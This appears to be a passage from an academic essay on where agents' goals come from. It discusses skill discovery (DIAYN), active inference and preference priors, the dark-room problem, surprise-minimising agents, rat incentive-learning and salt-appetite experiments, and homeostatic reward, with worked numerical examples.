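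Empowerment is hard to calculate in large worlds, as Hugessen and colleagues note, and practical methods often use a related measure. DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced, amounts to maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. At the start of each attempt the agent draws a number z at random, which stands for a skill, and it behaves accordingly until the attempt ends. A classifier looks at each state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is using skill z. The agent's reward is

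r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z),

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that skill. The agent also receives a bonus for acting as randomly as it can, which pushes the skills further apart.

If the robot learns three skills, it might use one to light the lamp, another to fill the cup and the third to shut the door. The classifier could then identify each skill with certainty, so every skill would earn a reward of ln 1 − ln(1/3), or about 1.10. The robot would have learned to fill the cup, but it would get the same reward for lighting the lamp or shutting the door.

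In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, a simulated two-legged cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. DIAYN treats falling over as no worse than running. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. To solve a particular task, Eysenbach and colleagues selected the skill that earned the most task reward and trained it further, which was faster than training from scratch. For a harder task, navigating between five waypoints, they trained a second controller that picked a new skill for the ant every 100 steps and received a reward at each waypoint. The ant learned this task, on which the best methods without such skills did poorly.

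The term −ln p(z) is the same in every state, but it determines whether the agent gains by staying alive. Suppose there are three equally likely skills and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.8 at every step. The reward is then −0.22 + 1.10 = 0.88 per step, or about 8.8 over ten steps, so the agent gains by carrying on. Without the term, the reward is −0.22 per step, and the agent does best to end the attempt as soon as it can. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term for this reason. In a footnote, they add that a designer can remove it for tasks such as mountain car, where a car must get up a hill and a quick end is desirable. The designer therefore decides whether the agent should try to survive, since the agent observes the same world with or without the term.

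Designers can steer skill discovery in other ways too. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the classifier use only the position of the ant's centre of mass, the skills differed in where the ant went, and the ant became better at navigation. Later methods, described in *COLLIE* (2026), use prior knowledge, safety constraints or people's choices between pairs of behaviours to reduce unnecessary exploration. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a system called Wayfarer discovers its skills while working on a task, so the task influences which skills it finds. Part of the motive is efficiency, since an agent can do far more distinguishable things than anyone has a use for. But which of those things are unnecessary already depends on what somebody wants.

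### Learning first, with the reward to come

Statistics can still do a great deal of the work before anyone decides what the agent should want. Suppose the robot has explored the room and recorded where each policy leads. Let M(s) be the number of visits a policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy under any reward function R is then

V = Σ M(s) R(s),

where the sum runs over all states. The robot can learn M without ever receiving a reward. Take a discount of 0.9, a jug on the shelf, and a task that ends as soon as one of the three outcomes occurs. For the policy of fetching the jug and pouring, M is 0.9 for the full cup and 0 for the lamp and the door. For the policy of lighting the lamp, M is 1 for the lamp and 0 for the rest. With a reward of 1 for a full cup, pouring is worth 0.9 and lighting the lamp 0, so the robot pours. With a reward of −1, pouring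 is worth −0.9, and the robot lights the lamp. The robot that wants the cup full and the robot that wants it empty could share every value of M.

No agent could keep a separate record for every policy in a large world. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, compress these records into two learned lists of numbers. F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent is heading if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy labelled z. B(s′) summarises what leads to state s′. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives an estimate of how often the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in its data. When the agent is given a reward function R, it averages R(s′)B(s′) over the states in its data. The result is the label z of a suitable policy, which the agent can follow immediately. Reversing the sign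 of the reward reverses the sign of z, so the agent switches to a different policy without learning anything new about the world.

What an agent explores affects how well it can prepare for rewards it has not met. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards, including versions of curiosity, novelty and skill discovery. Each agent explored for its intrinsic reward alone and used the experience to train a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to. A separate controller learned to earn a task reward by practising inside the model, without influencing the model or the exploration. In one test, a simulated walker explored in an environment meant for standing, and the controller then used the same model to learn standing, walking or running, depending on its reward.

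The hardest test was Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. After five million steps of exploration and no practice at the task, the best agent reached 51 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task reward. Keller and colleagues then let agents practice with the reward for 500,000 steps. The best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Pretraining therefore helps a lot, but on a complicated task it does not yet replace experience with the reward.

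Curiosity rewards did best overall, but no single reward was best in every setting. Methods that reward an agent for its abilities, a family that includes empowerment and DIAYN, did badly when the agent had to learn from images. Keller and colleagues could rank the 24 rewards only by how much task reward the agents earned afterwards. Baldassarre similarly argues that the benefits of curiosity in general come later, when an animal uses its knowledge to get food or a robot uses it to do what its owner wants. Researchers therefore often test curiosity in two phases and introduce the external tasks only in the second.

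### A statistic used as a reward

Rolf and Asada's own experiment with a reaching robot seems to contradict their claim that statistics carry no information about desire. The robot's reward is visual saliency, a measure of how much a part of an image stands out. A program blurs the camera image by increasing amounts, adds up the differences between the blurred versions, smooths the result and takes its highest value. This is a statistic of the robot's input, with no teacher or food involved, yet it can produce a goal, since it leads the robot to reach for objects.

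The puzzle goes away if we separate where a number comes from and how the learner uses it. The saliency comes from the image, but it acts as a reward because Rolf and Asada built the robot to treat higher values as better. With the opposite sign, the same images would favour keeping the hand away from the object. Burda and colleagues' curious agents show the difference more clearly because they use one number in two ways. Training adjusts the part of the agent that makes predictions to reduce the prediction error, and adjusts the policy to increase that same error, which serves as the policy's reward.

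Supervised, unsupervised and reward-based learning therefore differ in what the learner has to do: match a correct answer, model a pattern, or increase a quantity. Their signals can still come from the same source, since a pattern in the input can supply the quantity to increase, and so can a set of labelled examples, as with the open drawer. Rolf and Asada are right that modelling patterns cannot by itself produce a desire, because the two robots that disagree about the cup would learn the same model. Rewards can still come from patterns, and Rolf and Asada probably don't mean to deny this, since they explicitly allow rewards that an agent computes internally.

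This defence makes their conclusion weaker than it first appears. If any quantity that a learner tries to increase counts as a reward, then "goals come from reward" means only that something must count as better for the agent, without specifying what or why. The defence also assumes that modelling the world and wanting something are separate roles. Supporters of active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce prediction error, think a single role can cover both.

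## Can a system that only reduces prediction error have preferences?

Someone who expects a full cup and finds an empty one can accept that the cup is empty or fill it. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between an agent's beliefs and its observations. Perception changes the beliefs, and action changes the observations. Both keep down free energy, which the agent can calculate and which is never smaller than its surprise at what it observes.

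Such an agent still needs a reason to fill the cup instead of accepting that it is empty. A designer can provide one by making the agent's model expect the desired outcome. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, gives the example of an agent with a prior "belief" that it will be fed. If no food arrives, the agent's observations contradict this belief, and it can remove the contradiction by finding something to eat. A probability distribution that assigns high probability to desired observations is called a preference prior. With such a prior, an agent seems able to want things even though it only reduces prediction error, which would be a problem for Rolf and Asada's claim that the statistics of the input contain no information about desire.

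### Expected free energy

To decide what to do next, the agent has to compare outcomes that it has not observed yet. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the quantity it minimises, the expected free energy, as a sum of two parts:

G = Σ Q(s) ln(Q(s)/C(s)) + Σ Q(s) H(s).

Q(s) is the probability that a policy will lead to state s, according to the agent's model of the world. C(s) is the probability of s under the preference prior. The first sum, the risk, measures how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones. H(s) is the entropy of the observations that state s produces, so the second sum, the ambiguity, measures how unclear the agent expects its observations to be.

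Suppose the robot can continue with its usual policy, which leads to the lit lamp, the full cup and the shut door with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or switch to a pouring policy, for which the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. It can see all three outcomes clearly, so the ambiguity is 0. If the preference prior is also (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the risk of the usual policy is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 1.075 − 0.294 + 0 = 0.78.

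The pouring policy matches the prior exactly, so its risk is 0. The result changes if the robot copies its prior from its 100 past observations.

| Preference prior (lamp, cup, door) | Risk of the usual policy | Risk of the pouring policy | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in by the designer: 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0 | Switches to pouring |
| Copied from experience: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.61 | Carries on as usual |

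In both rows the robot makes the same predictions and minimises the same quantity, so its choice depends entirely on the prior. The prior in the second row comes from the observations. The 0.8 in the first row is not based on the observations, and the designer chose it out of a desire for full cups.

The ambiguity matters when the robot cannot see well. Suppose it can pour from either side of the table, but from one side its camera reads "full" or "empty" with equal probability whatever the cup contains. Both sides lead to the same outcomes and carry the same risk, but the bad view adds an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the robot pours from the side with the clear view. An active inference agent thus looks for informative observations without a separate reward for curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues expect it to explore until it has resolved enough uncertainty, then act mainly on its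 preferences.

### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprises, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, but people and animals don't do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations. The agent minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m, and most animals' models lead them to expect light, food and company. Animals that evolved to live in caves would not find a dark room surprising. For example, if the robot shuts the door and leaves it shut, its observations never vary, so their entropy is 0. But under a preference prior of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), a shut door has a surprise of −ln 0.1,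 or 2.30, every time the robot looks, while a cup that is always full has a surprise of only 0.22.

Thornton thinks this answer makes the theory too flexible. He imagines four cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities in different ways. Each sees the same pink blob. One assigns the highest probability to images of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects every surface to have a texture, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third, with human knowledge of football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Since almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some model, the principle does not predict what an agent will do until someone specifies the model. But if surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the agent should go to the dark room.

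Friston replies that only one of these cameras would have the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that this reply assumes the cameras have a job to do and a period over which to average surprise. He also doubts that the principle could pick out the best inhabitant of a wood where many species live successfully.

Friston's distinction answers the dark-room objection, because an agent with a suitable model will leave the room. But the answer relies on giving the agent expectations that are not just a record of how often things happen, which is the point Rolf and Asada need. An agent with only such a record would have no reason to leave a room it was used to.

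The dispute resumed when Sun and Firestone (2020) argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that an agent can "hack" the aim of reducing prediction error by moving somewhere predictable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answered in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that aims to reduce its long-run errors has to explore, so it will leave the dark room. This explains why an animal would investigate a noise that might be a predator. It is less convincing for some of Sun and Firestone's examples, such as dancing, giving to charity, reading poetry and riding rollercoasters, because people do not seem to do these things to make better predictions later.

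Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark gave a different answer in *Controlled Optimism*. Sun and Firestone summarise it in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* as a bias towards optimism. People predict full bellies and stable blood sugar, so when they are hungry they eat to make the prediction come true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends the general theory but rejects calling this optimism. An agent that expected to sit in the dark would also make its prediction come true by going there, and nobody would call that optimistic. The prediction of a full belly looks optimistic only because we already know that people want to eat.

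Klein raises a separate objection about mechanism. He compares theories of the brain with theories of grammar, which can generate all the right sentences and still be wrong about how speakers produce them. Similarly, one can find a prior to fit any behaviour, but this does not explain how a brain with limited space, speed and energy can be motivated. The objection is serious for active inference as a theory of the brain, but it matters less for which information separates goals from non-goals, because a preference prior could contain that information even if no brain stores it in this form.

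### Agents that minimise surprise

Engineers have built agents that have no preference prior and minimise surprise relative to their own experience. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reward, ln p, as Hugessen and colleagues' agent that caught butterflies, and starts a fresh estimate p in every round. The policy also takes the current estimate as an input, so the agent can learn to accept surprises now in order to have fewer later. The paper's example is a robot that builds a shelter. Being inside is unfamiliar at first, but after a while it is far more predictable than the weather outside.

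In Tetris, where a player must fit falling blocks into complete rows before they pile up to the top, the agent learned to play almost perfectly. After 3,000 rounds of training it no longer lost, matching an agent trained on a penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty produced increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In a set of experiments on a simulated human body, the agent learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects were thrown at it, whereas a novelty-seeking agent jumped off both. Berseth and colleagues repeated the game experiments with six random starting points and the simulated body experiments with twelve.

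Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disorder increases unless the agent acts to prevent it. They checked this by comparing the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of the states a random agent visited. In Tetris, their agent lowered entropy by 11.9, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5, because the falling blocks already provide nearly all the possible novelty. In the Atari game Berzerk, their agent lowered entropy by 2.9, while the novelty-seeking agent raised it by 17.2. For this reason, they expected their method to do badly in most Atari games. The agent that stood still in Hugessen and colleagues' motionless maze had in effect found a dark room, so the objection is practical as well as philosophical.

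Even in an unstable environment, an agent may have more than one way to make its observations predictable. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end. The doors were in different places each time, so looking for them led to more surprises at first. The agent did not explore enough to reach the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places. It then reached the room despite the early surprises and spent the rest of the round there in safety.

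These agents behave as if they wanted tidy boards and firm ground, although no one rewarded them for either. In Tetris, this probably works because each round starts with an empty board, so the agent is used to a nearly empty board, which is also a good position under the rules. In the robot's room, there is no such link between what is familiar and what the designer wants.

Berseth and colleagues could also make the agent pursue a state they chose. Before a round of Tetris, they filled its record of past states with boards showing either a solid box of blocks or a checkerboard. The agent then tried to build that pattern, with no other change to the algorithm. The added boards made the desired state look familiar, as the designer's prior did in the robot's room.

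### Is a preference prior a reward under another name?

Supporters of active inference often present it as an alternative to reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) trained an agent to solve the mountain-car problem and emphasised that they did not need notions of reward, value or utility. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as a control method that needs no explicit reward function, but the paper's model contains preferences about future observations, which it calls "goals". *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* describes the general procedure as replacing cost functions with prior beliefs.

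Da Costa and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Given a reward function R, the corresponding preference prior is

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′)),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and β measures how strongly the agent is motivated by reward. If the full cup earns 1, the other outcomes earn 0 and β is ln 8, or 2.08, the result is exactly the designer's prior of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). One can also go the other way, because the logarithm of a preference prior is a reward function, apart from the scale β and a constant that does not affect which state is best.

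Reward maximisation and active inference can still lead to different behaviour. A robot that maximises reward would fill the cup every time. Under the prior of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), always filling the cup has a risk of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, while filling it 80 percent of the time has a risk of 0. The active inference robot prefers the second option because it tries to match the prior rather than get its favourite outcome as often as possible. The difference disappears as β grows. With β at 5, the prior gives the full cup a probability of 0.987, and the risk is 0.01 for always filling the cup and 0.37 for filling it 80 percent of the time.

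Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β increases without limit, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also earns the most expected reward. If several sequences are equally good, the agent chooses one that keeps its options open. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and can correctly infer the state of the world. Even then, standard active inference is guaranteed to choose the best actions only when it plans one step ahead, because it takes into account later actions that the agent would reject once it got there. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will go on to choose well, and it finds the best actions for any finite number of steps.

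*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) compares active inference with control as inference, a related method that also treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. In control as inference, the agent has an accurate model of what its actions lead to. It assumes a good outcome and infers which actions would probably have led to it. In active inference, the model is biased towards predicting what the agent wants. Both methods need a reward, which enters the calculation as a condition in control as inference and as a prior in active inference.

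The bias in the model makes "belief" a misleading word for a preference prior. Ordinary beliefs change with the evidence. If the robot revised its 0.8 for the full cup as it would revise a prediction, 100 observations with only 30 full cups would pull the figure down towards 0.3, and its preference for full cups would weaken. The formula for expected free energy avoids this by using separate distributions, so evidence about what actions lead to changes Q but leaves C as the designer set it. An active inference model can also leave preferences out. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* mentions laboratory tasks in which people watch moving dots and report their direction. A model of someone doing this task doesn't need to assume that the person prefers dots to move one way.

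Active inference therefore does not show that modelling the world is enough to produce desires. It uses one formula for perceiving and acting, but the formula needs a preference prior as well as a model, and the prior plays the role of a reward function. Friston and his colleagues are right that the agent needs no special reward signal from its surroundings. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that treat a reward as one more observation, but someone still has to designate that observation as preferred.

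A preference prior is in one respect closer than a reward to Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal. The prior refers directly to the states the agent should bring about, and it provides the point of completion that the definition requires, because the agent has fully succeeded when the risk reaches 0.

### Inherited and learned priors

An animal has no designer to write in its priors. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes them to natural selection, which has left animals averse to dehydration and low blood sugar, and to learning from experience. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain how such priors could survive contrary evidence. In their account, a prediction works as a goal when it has high precision, meaning that the brain gives it a lot of weight. Predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it when the agent repeats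 an action until it becomes a habit, or when a child adopts the expectations of its parents and friends. The order of importance can change, and in a hunger striker other predictions outweigh even the expectation of food.

Habit is a doubtful source of first goals. According to *Active inference and learning*, agents form habits by extracting what stays the same across their goal-directed behaviour, so the goals must come before the habits. Berseth and colleagues' agents show that familiarity can guide behaviour without an earlier goal, but only towards whatever the agent has met most often. An agent could also adopt other people's expectations, but that leaves open where those people got their goals, as with the chain of teachers.

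The remaining possibility is that animals inherit the expectation of having enough water. Animals that did not expect this, and so did nothing when they ran short, would have left few descendants. The inherited expectation could be described as a statistical summary of the states in which an animal's ancestors spent their lives. Unlike the robot's record of lamps, cups and doors, this summary contains information about what is good for the animal, because animals that spent their time in fatal states are missing from it.

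## Why is reward said to be the most basic form of value, and where does it come from?

Ruling out labels and statistics does not show that reward works. Rolf and Asada give one positive reason for choosing reward, which is that it expresses value in its most primitive form. Suppose the robot's designer puts a float in the cup and wires it to the robot, so that the robot receives a 1 whenever the cup is full and a 0 otherwise. These two numbers rank the outcomes, because the robot's learning algorithm makes it repeat whatever led to the higher one. Frequencies alone could not rank the three outcomes.

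The float also works on the robot's first day, before the robot has any concept of a cup or can tell one from a lamp in its camera images. The same number can then train whatever the robot builds later, including its values for earlier steps such as fetching the jug. The robot can arrive at the idea of a full cup by noting what the most valuable situations have in common. "Primitive" here seems to mean that other forms of value can depend on reward, while reward need not depend on them.

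Rolf and Asada's first proposition applies this to goals. They write that goals "do not themselves determine a desire, but rather describe it", and that lower-level systems such as rewards and values determine it. An engineer could test whether the goal depends on the reward or the reward on the goal. If the engineer moves the wire from the cup to the lamp, the robot will, after some practice, pursue the lit lamp, and its goal will change to match. If the engineer leaves the wire alone and overwrites the goal in the robot's memory with "lamp on", the robot will light the lamp for a while, receive no reward and go back to the cup.

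A description can also be wrong. If the owner has only used a red cup, the robot may form the goal "red cup full" and ignore a blue cup, even if filling the blue one would earn the same reward. In Rolf and Asada's view, the robot has misdescribed its own desire, and more experience of rewards can correct the description.

### Reward in theories of desire

Some philosophers have reached a similar position by asking what a desire is. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), connected desire with reinforcement, the process by which an outcome makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did. On his account, a rat's desire for food is an internal state that causes food to reinforce whatever movement produced it.

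Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) describes three things that usually accompany a desire: an urge to act, pleasure at getting what is desired, and a signal from which the brain learns. Schroeder argues that only the learning signal, which he links to dopamine release, is essential. On this view, to desire something is to represent it in a way that contributes to the signal. A wish for a sunny day is therefore a desire, since good weather can affect the signal even though nobody can produce it. Rolf and Asada could agree that the wish is a desire but say that it is not a goal.

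Schroeder's theory may get the order wrong. Perhaps a football fan's brain produces a learning signal after a win because the fan already wanted the team to win. The fan's brain also has to represent a win before it can treat one as a reward, so the claim that reward needs no concept of the outcome is true of the float, and probably of the taste of sugar, but not of the win.

In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how such concepts could become attached to simple rewards. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that does not. The learning part builds a model of the world. The other part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of innate circuits that respond to the state of the body and to a limited set of predictions from the learning part. These circuits contain no concept of a sandwich. They help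 determine what Byrnes calls valence, a signal of how good the current thought or plan is. A plan with positive valence tends to go ahead. When eating a sandwich turns out well, the learning part begins to predict high valence for thoughts about sandwiches. This marks the animal's learned concept of a sandwich as good, although its genes could not have specified that.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a similar division for machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has a cost module with two parts. A fixed part, which training cannot change, computes the machine's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts its future discomfort. The machine uses a world model to simulate the results of different actions and carries out those with the lowest predicted cost.

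In these accounts, more complicated desires depend on something simple and built in, but the accounts differ on what it does. Dretske and Schroeder define desire by its role in learning. In LeCun's design, the machine uses its built-in cost mainly to evaluate plans, so it could in principle prefer an outcome it had only imagined and never been rewarded for. Two sets of experiments on rats seem at first to give opposite answers about whether animals can do this.

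### Rats that have to taste the outcome first

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found that rats trained to work for a drink while thirsty work less for it when they are no longer thirsty only if they have already tasted it while not thirsty. If bodily needs controlled the rats' wants directly, they should work less as soon as they are no longer thirsty, even without that earlier taste.

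Their first experiments used 32 rats, which were thirsty on some days and free to drink water on others. Half tasted a flavoured, nutritious solution on thirsty days, and the other half tasted it on days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of each group got free access to water again. The lever delivered nothing during the 30-minute test, so the rats could not find out how much they liked the solution in their present state.

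| State when the rats first tasted the drink | State during the test | Lever presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats in the first row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row were no thirstier than those in the first, but they had never tasted the drink in that state and kept pressing as if they still needed it. Their 107 percent was not reliably higher than the thirsty rats' results, which is unsurprising with only eight rats in each group.

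Lopez and colleagues tested whether the rats had simply lost interest in the box where they used to get the drink. They trained 24 other rats to get one solution by pressing a lever and a different one by pulling a chain. Each rat had tasted one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that used to produce the solution they had tasted while not thirsty. Since the lever and the chain were in the same box, the rats must have remembered which action led to which drink.

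Other experiments found the same pattern with thirst, heat and hunger. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained rats while hungry and tested them while thirsty. The rats worked harder for sugar water than for dry food only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. In a 1979 study by Hendersen and Graham, rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot place kept avoiding it in a cold one, unless they had already felt the lamp in the cold. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues repeated the result with hunger and food pellets in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, a 1994 paper by Dickinson and Balleine, concludes that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. Psychologists call this process incentive learning.

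This fits the idea that reward trains the values above it. When the rat drinks, its body responds well or badly, and the rat remembers the result together with the state it was in. It later uses this remembered value to decide whether to press the lever. If it has no memory from its present state, it uses the value it learned in another state, even if that leads it to work for something it no longer needs.

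### Rats that want what they have only hated

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which rats did not need to taste the outcome first. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquids directly into the mouth. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth. The rats reacted with disgust and learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever was followed by nothing, and they mostly ignored it.

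After at least 50 pairings of the lever and the salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the salt lever came out again, but no salt water followed. The rats went to the lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, once the rats had recovered from the shortage, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

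A simple learning rule cannot explain the sudden change. In model-free learning, an agent stores one number V for how good a cue is, and after each outcome moves it part of the way towards the reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Suppose V starts at 0, the disgusting salt has a reward of −1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. After 50 pairings, V is −0.995. If the salt then becomes pleasant, with a reward of 1, V rises above 0 only after seven more tastes. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before they had tasted the salt as pleasant.

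Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have used a model of what the lever leads to. The rats remembered that saltiness followed the lever, and worked out the value of saltiness when they saw the lever again. But an ordinary model, which would value saltiness by how good it had been in the past, would not have been enough, because the rats had only bad memories of it.

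Robinson and Berridge explain the result with *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds the present state of the body to the calculation. Leaving out later rewards, the value of the cue is

r + ln κ,

where r is the learned reward and κ stands for the bodily state, with κ = 1 for the state in which the animal learned. If r is −1 and κ rises to 20, the value goes from −1 to about 2. It matters that the formula adds the logarithm of κ, because multiplying −1 by 20 would make the lever even more repulsive. The increase must also apply specifically to salt, since the other levers became no more attractive. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning as a theory of animal behaviour, criticise this kind of theory for not explaining exactly how the brain represents the state of the body or how an animal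 chooses which appetite to satisfy.

The brain mechanism is also uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that activity in several reward-related areas, including one that contains dopamine neurons, rose most when rats short of salt encountered the salt lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of these areas, did not change animals' appetite for salt, so dopamine there may not be necessary for wanting salt. Schroeder ties desire to learning, and the experiment measured appetite, so the result does not refute him.

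### Why the two results differ

Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is that the state of the body can change the effect of a cue immediately, but it affects a chosen action only through what the animal has learned about the outcome. The salt lever was purely a cue, because the salt arrived whatever the rat did, whereas the rats in Lopez and colleagues' experiments had to press a lever to get their drink.

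Byrnes thinks the delay before the outcome may matter more. The salt arrived directly after the lever had been out for eight seconds, whereas a rat that works for food has to press the lever, walk to the food tray and open its flap. Balleine's 1992 study of hunger supports him. Rats that had learned the task while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but did not go on to open the flap. Pressing the lever and opening the flap are both actions, so the difference between cues and actions does not explain this. The smell of food near the flap might, but in a later experiment that tested the delay more systematically, incentive learning made only a slight difference for almost immediate outcomes and a bigger one for more distant outcomes.

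Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he came close to the stalls and saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

In Byrnes's account, the learning part of the brain sends the innate circuits two kinds of prediction. One is a general prediction of valence, based on what has turned out well before, which can guide plans that take weeks. The other kind predicts bodily reactions, such as salivating or feeling sick, and fades when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. When salt is imminent, the innate circuits receive a salt-related prediction and can respond according to whether the body needs salt. When a drink is several steps away, the rat has only its prediction of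 valence, which it must have learned from experience. Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis. It fits both results, but he already knew them when he developed it.

The salt experiment requires a change to Rolf and Asada's argument. They asked which learning signal could separate goals from non-goals, but these rats had never received a positive signal for strong salt. Their wiring gave them a reward function, a rule for rating outcomes, that rated saltiness as good when they were short of salt, even though they had never been short of it before. The first proposition still holds, because a lower-level system determined what the rats wanted. But an agent can want something without having learned to want it from rewards, if it can predict the outcome and has a built-in way to rate it.

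### Reward functions from evolution

As with a teacher, we have to explain where a reward function that can rate something new comes from. Juechems and Summerfield call a version of this problem the reward paradox. A video game gives a player points, but nothing in nature gives an animal points for eating an apple. The animal gets only a taste, which is an observation like any other until the animal's brain treats it as good. In this sense, all of an animal's rewards are internal.

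One explanation is that natural selection produced brains that treat certain observations as good, just as it could have produced the inherited expectation of having enough water. Natural selection doesn't require anyone to want anything, so the chain of reward-givers can end there, unlike the chain of teachers.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated such a process in *Where do rewards come from?* (2009). They distinguished an agent's fitness, which measured how well its whole life went, from the reward it learned from during that life, and searched for the reward functions that led to the highest fitness. In one environment, the agent found food by opening boxes, and its fitness depended only on eating. The best reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life, so an agent rewarded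 only for eating would have learned nothing from its reward in that period. An agent also rewarded for opening boxes had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

The best reward for a learner can therefore differ from the standard by which evolution, or a researcher, judges the learner. A comment on *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats*, an earlier essay about the salt experiment, makes the same point about real animals. Evolution selected rats for genetic fitness, but rats have no concept of it. Their motivations include an appetite for salt when they need it.

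Evolution explains some rewards much better than others. Juechems and Summerfield do not doubt that animals inherit mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. It is harder to see how a fixed rule for turning tastes into rewards could take account of moods and moral beliefs.

### Reward as a return to balance

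Homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and water content near suitable levels, offers a way to calculate rewards that change with need. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed this idea in a 2014 paper on homeostatic reinforcement learning, and Juechems and Summerfield build on it. Each quantity has a set point, the level the body maintains. The distance d measures how far the body is from all its set points together. In a simple version,

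d = √(Σ (set point − level)²),

where the sum runs over the quantities, and the reward for an action is the fall in distance:

r = d(before) − d(after).

An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. The table shows what a meal or a drink of 3 units would be worth to it, and what the same drink would be worth if the animal were short only of food.

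| Short of food | Short of water | What it does | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Eats 3 units | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | Drinks 3 units | 5.00 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0 | Drinks 3 units | 3.00 | 4.24 | −1.24 |
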